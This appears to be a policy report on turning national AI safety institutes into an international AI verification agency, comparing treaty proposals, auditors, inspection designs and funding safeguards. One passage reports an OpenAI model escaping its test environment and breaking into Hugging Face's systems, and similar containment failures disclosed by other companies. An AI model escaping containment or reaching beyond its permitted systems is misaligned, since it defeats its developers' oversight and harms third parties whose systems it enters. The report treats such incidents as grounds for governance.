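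Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The plan grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. Industry funding could solve the salary problem at AISI, but it would make the testers financially dependent on the companies they tested.

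The AI companies' plan is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and gets its money from them. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is, because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, and most firms that sell securities to the public have to join it. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. They now plan to proceed without that oversight and have not said how they would enforce their rules.

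Smaller developers have another objection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. He has an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes with all three companies behind the body, but his complaint is reasonable, because testing rules that require enormous amounts of computing power would cost the largest companies proportionally less.

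#### Auditors under the White House accord

AI companies may have outside auditors before there is a standards authority. In September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Butcher calls self-regulation. On 3 December the White House said that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they have a common standard to apply.

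These auditors could see documents and internal procedures that AISI does not see. They might learn, for example, whether a company followed its own rules during training or whether managers overruled a safety team. But each company will choose and pay its auditor, and an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. If the companies' standards authority also certified the auditors, the industry would control both the checks and who qualifies to carry them out.

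An audit of this kind would also differ from treaty verification, because it would establish whether a company had kept its promises to the White House, not whether the United States had kept its promises to other states. It would presumably not cover laboratories run by the American military.

### Working together, forming blocs or setting the rules early

Governments have already experienced some of the risks in these arrangements, while others are still only predictions.

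| Risk | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence so far, or evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A company withholds a major model from an institute | Has happened | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests |
| A government restricts foreign access to its companies' models | Has happened | The June export order and the September request |
| Institutes lack the records needed to check training | Has happened | AISI receives no details of how companies train their models |
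| Company ties weaken an institute's findings | Only argued | An institute would drop or soften a result under company pressure |
| Rival bodies reject each other's findings | Only argued | Governments would accept or dismiss a test according to who ran it |
| Companies' standards become the international rules | Only argued | States would copy them into law or a treaty with few changes |

The new bodies could also work well together. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each state keeps accounts of its own nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks them independently. For AI, company auditors could play a role like the state's by making sure that training records were complete and preserved. National institutes could test the models, and an international verifier could sample the records and repeat some of the tests. Most of this would be cheaper than sending international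 staff to examine everything.

For this to work, the verifier would need a right to see the original records. If it received only an auditor's summary, it could not tell whether the auditor had missed something or helped to hide it. Governments could ask now for contracts that require auditors to keep their evidence for several years and let a future inspectorate see it. Such contracts would not commit any state to a limit on AI.

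#### Could two blocs still verify an agreement?

The Network and the Shanghai organisation could develop into separate systems, each trusted mainly by its own members. Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency are a fairly encouraging precedent, because they eventually divided the work of inspection. But Euratom's members were mostly allies of the United States, and Moscow accepted the arrangement because the Agency could check Euratom's findings. Two AI bodies led by rival powers would have no higher authority to check their findings.

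Rival blocs could still inspect each other, as Argentina and Brazil do through ABACC. A Chinese team might examine American data centres while an American team examined Chinese ones, using instruments both sides had tested. This would suit an agreement between two main rivals better than a worldwide one, and a separate institution on each side might help by giving inspectors an employer they trusted. Blocs would become a serious obstacle if each developed its own definitions and instruments and refused to recognise the other's.

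American restrictions on access could also give inspectors more places to check. RUSI argues that cutting off foreigners encourages other governments to support their own models. A group of British companies, including BAE Systems, has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the European Commission is promoting European alternatives. Some of these projects will probably fail or stay well behind the leaders. If several succeed, an agreement between the United States and China will cover less of frontier AI than it would today.

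#### Standards before most states have a seat

The Network's members represent 35 states, counting every country in the EU. Even if none of them also signed the Shanghai agreement, the two groups would include at most 64 of the UN's 193 members. At least 129 states, about two-thirds, belong to neither. Those states also have no say in the companies' standards authority, which could operate for most of 2027 before leaders meet in Manchester.

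Waiting for all 193 UN member states to agree would leave the institutes with little to test. Early technical standards for AI also become outdated quickly, as AISI found when models became too capable for its cyber ranges within months. A hacking test chosen in 2027 will probably be useless by the time any treaty enters into force, so governments that missed the first discussion will have another chance to take part.

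Rules on who may certify an auditor, what counts as a serious incident and which records a company must keep are likely to last longer. Companies will build software and contracts around them, and auditors will build businesses on them. Koremenos and colleagues similarly argued that international institutions often preserve their founders' arrangements after power has shifted. Governments outside the early groups would therefore gain more from a say in these rules than from a vote on individual tests.

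## Published proposals for turning the institutes into an agency

Researchers have published several designs for an international AI inspectorate. Of the four compared here, only one would give the main job to the existing AI safety institutes. Two would create a new agency by treaty, and the fourth would create a body that sets safety standards and records accidents, without waiting for states to accept limits.

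### Giving the institutes the power to stop a model

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and then drafted the main terms of their own treaty. Under this treaty, the institutes would set and revise a threshold of training computation. They or other public bodies would test each model above that threshold during development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the developer would have to pause work on the model. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management, and cloud providers would report how much computation their customers used.

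Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty because harm from AI crosses borders and competing governments may neglect safety. The United States and China would both have to join. The plan builds on the institutes because British and American testers have already examined models together. These technical bodies would exist before the treaty, but only the treaty would give them legal powers.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a network with authority to pause development, but under their detailed terms the institutes only make the finding, and each state has to enforce it. A government that wanted its own company to continue could accept the finding and not enforce it.

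The terms also leave the burden of proof unclear. They call for the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but they require a pause when the institutes determine that it does. Testers will often be unable to establish either, and Britain's institute has itself warned that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A treaty would have to specify whether development continues in such cases. Many large projects might stop if developers had to prove safety, but few would if the institutes had to prove danger.

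Scientists from the United States, China, Britain and other countries suggested a similar sequence in 2024. National authorities would register AI systems and then agree on red lines, such as a system's ability to copy itself, according to a news report republished by Portside. Fortune (2024) describes a new international body as a long-term aim. Several governments now have institutes but have not agreed on the red lines.

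### Creating a new agency by treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research group that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. Its draft treaty appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the notes to Article III, the treaty calls for a new agency because AI has no existing equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty could appoint.

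The proposed International Superintelligence Agency would have much more power than any AI institute has now. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Developers would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, and the agency could order them to pause. States would also have to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared buildings. Even at full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

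States would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find and move these chips, while the agency monitored them. The chemical weapons inspectorate had four years to prepare before its treaty took effect. The agency would need trained inspectors from the start, but Article III does not provide for recruiting them beforehand.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later plan from MIRI's technical governance team, is similar but divides power differently. It would put a technical body under a council that at first has only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each reported training run in person. In the earlier draft, a majority of a 15-member council could approve a surprise inspection in the United States over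 American objections. That rule would be better at catching a powerful country that cheats, but the United States would probably never agree to it. The two-member council is easier to accept, but either government could block a surprise inspection on its own territory.

The draft treaty's annotations advise against smaller first steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. Scher and colleagues, however, describe such steps in what they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". In it, the United States and China research verification, exchange confidential information about powerful systems and test ways to check how chips are used, all before a treaty founds the new body. Technical trials could therefore come before the agency even in a plan where the treaty creates it.

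Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who analysed the Uppsala treaty data, also want a purpose-built inspectorate and would not give the work to the International Atomic Energy Agency. They take a treaty with many parties as given and ask what inspection system it would need, so they do not say which states must join. Their system has three layers:

- a worldwide monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing
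- inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites and investigate anomalies or requests from states
- some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse a powerful rival

Automatic triggers for inspections would need careful limits. The power-monitoring method that Kimpson and colleagues simulated would produce about three false alarms a day at each site, or almost 300 a day across 100 sites. Inspectors could not make a visit for every alarm. The agency could first request records, and send inspectors only if the records did not explain the alarm.

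The inspectorate would also have to compete for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the nuclear and chemical agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than Britain spends on its institute. Governments could afford that but might find it hard to pay inspectors several times as much as their own ministers.

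### Starting with a register of accidents

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a body that would set standards for *containment* and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Containment means the measures that keep an AI model from reaching outside systems during development and testing.

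The scientists were concerned about actual incidents. During the summer, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as Riehl (2026) recounts in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Other companies then disclosed similar incidents. The scientists want developers to report containment failures to the new body, which would later make them public. They argue that learning and accountability require this openness, according to the Spanish news agency EFE's report for CNN Chile, *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026).

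Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. Even if he is right, that is no reason to reject a register, because engineers can learn from one another's failures. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, objects that the AI Act is already sufficient for such risks, but the Act would not help much with an American model kept out of the European market.

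States could create the scientists' proposed body before agreeing to limit AI development. News accounts of the letter do not specify a founding treaty or a list of essential members. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a more powerful "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models and receive incident reports. The board would need governments to accept its decisions, whereas a register could begin with companies willing to report.

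### Four routes from the institutes to a verifier

The arms control cases suggest four ways to turn today's institutes into an agency. These routes and their warning signs are inferences from those cases, not plans that governments have adopted.

| Route | First step | Who must consent | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical group with a mandate | Governments give their experts a specific question | The United States, China and a few other governments | American and Chinese engineers have held no joint trial after two years |
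| Accredited national laboratories | Institutes take blind tests | The institutes and their ministries, then the later agency's members | Governments accept results only from allies |
| Agency founded by statute | A conference adopts a statute without limits on AI | The founding governments and often their parliaments | The agency holds conferences but nobody invites its inspectors |
| Preparatory commission | Signatories set it up when they sign the treaty | All signatories, who must already have agreed on limits | Essential states do not ratify, and the limits become outdated |

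#### A technical group

Governments could give AI experts a mandate like the one the test-ban seismologists had, which left the political question to governments. Since Washington opposes global regulation, the American-Chinese AI dialogue could commission the experts' work, and other countries' institutes could join later.

In its first two years, the group could choose a few promises that states might one day make and write a common form for declaring a training run. Engineers could then train a small model in one country while a team from the other checked the records. The host could secretly falsify some records, and if the visiting team kept missing them, the method would need more work.

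Researchers have already cooperated without their governments, but on an easier task that didn't require anyone to give outsiders access to a data centre. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed minimum safeguards for AI that automates AI research. The team included people from Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan and Tsinghua universities, and Western organisations.

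#### Accredited laboratories

Institutes could also qualify early for work that a future agency might give them, as the Finnish chemists did. In the first two years, they could complete two rounds of blind tests and agree on when a laboratory should be disqualified. Altered training records would suit these tests well, because the organisers would know which records were false.

The future agency could require two laboratories in different countries to examine each sample. If each independently missed a fifth of the false records, only 4 per cent would get past both. More would get past both if the laboratories used the same methods, so the agency should not require identical methods.

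Secrecy makes this harder for tests of models. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to examine the inner workings only of models from their own countries, so they would have to recognise one another's results. If only American testers could examine an American model closely, China would want at least to have an observer present or to repeat part of the test at a neutral site.

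#### A statute before any limits

The International Atomic Energy Agency began with a statute and useful work, and the Call for Control could lead to a similar agency for AI. The new agency could start with the accident register and inspect sites only when states invited it. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for joining an AI agreement. Following the nuclear example, governments might offer chips or access to models in return for inspections.

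Two years might be enough to negotiate the statute but not to bring it into force. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Statute took effect more than three years after Eisenhower proposed the agency. Until the new statute takes effect, a temporary office could run the register with staff lent by the institutes.

This route carries the greatest risk that governments will use the agency as a substitute for limits. It also needs both main powers. Without China, the agency would compete with the new organisation in Shanghai, and without the United States it would have little influence over most frontier developers.

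#### A preparatory commission

A preparatory commission can begin work only after states have agreed on limits, but its staff would then know what they will have to check. Over two years, they could train inspectors, rehearse inspections in volunteers' data centres and identify the largest clusters of chips. The institutes could lend engineers and laboratories. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would require clusters equivalent to 10,000 H100s to be registered on the first day and those equivalent to 1,000 by the tenth day. To meet those deadlines, a commission would have to do most of the work beforehand.

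Delay would also weaken the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. Over four years, the time the chemical weapons commission took, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 81. A model that needed about 8 × 10²⁵ operations when states signed would then fit under a limit of 10²⁴. The AI treaty's commission should therefore be able to recommend new limits before the treaty takes effect.

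Governments could combine these routes. A technical group could design the methods while the institutes qualified as laboratories, and a preparatory commission could later take over the results.

### Safeguards for starting early

Some answers to the risks of an early body come from published plans, and others are inferences from past cases.

| Risk | Possible safeguard | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals distrust the methods | Joint American-Chinese exercises, starting with open models | Scher and colleagues' scenario includes joint tests, starting with open models is an inference |
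| A company or government withholds a model | A written right of access | Scholefield and colleagues propose required testing, exempting inspectors from export orders is an inference |
| One funder gains control | Contributions from many sources | If Anyone Builds It combines required and voluntary payments, a cap on each funder is an inference |
| A powerful state protects a violator | Automatic triggers for inspection | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
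| Limits become outdated | Emergency changes that last 30 days unless the council approves them | Scher and colleagues |
| Governments use the body to delay limits | An expiry date | Inference from the UN Forum on Forests |

#### Joint exercises and access

Chinese experts should help design the exercises from the beginning. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind presented his American-led testing body as a starting point for international standards, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why China would follow an American organisation. After working together on open models, both sides could practise exchanging urgent warnings. Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, quotes one source who can imagine sharing a safety warning with China about a model that could help build a biological weapon.

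A written right of access should state which version of a model testers will receive, when, and for how long. Hassabis suggested that companies could volunteer models for review 30 days before a wide release, according to SiliconANGLE. Thirty days is long enough for many hacking tests, but to check a limit on training, inspectors would need access to the records while training was under way.

The host government should also sign the access terms, because Britain's trouble in 2026 came partly from the White House. The terms should exempt named foreign staff from export orders and require notice to every participant if the government or company refuses access. Until there is a treaty, a government could still override the terms in an emergency, but the other participants would know.

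#### Money

Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, only council members, initially the United States and China, pay for the regular budget. If they paid equal shares, either could halve the budget by withholding its contribution. The earlier MIRI draft divides the cost among all parties on a scale based on UN contributions and allows voluntary payments for research.

A body without a treaty cannot require payments from countries that have not joined. It could cap contributions from any one government or company at a quarter of its budget, so that losing a funder would leave at least three-quarters. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a pooled fund for independent AI assessors, run by a separate non-profit. Assessors would need strong security and experience probing models for weaknesses. If companies paid into such a fund, they would not choose their own assessors or pay them directly.

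#### An expiry date

Governments could set up a technical body for five years and let it close unless they voted to renew it. Ministers would then have to defend its record regularly, and could not point to it forever as proof that they were acting.

Strictly requiring the body to close if no agreement follows would be a mistake, however. The test-ban seismologists began in 1976, so a five-year limit would have ended their work in 1981, three years before their first worldwide test. Renewal should depend on technical results, such as a successful joint trial, and on a public statement from each government about what still prevents negotiations. If the body closed anyway, it should give its methods and non-sensitive data to a public archive. If it met its technical targets and governments still refused to negotiate, they could no longer plausibly blame a lack of verification methods.
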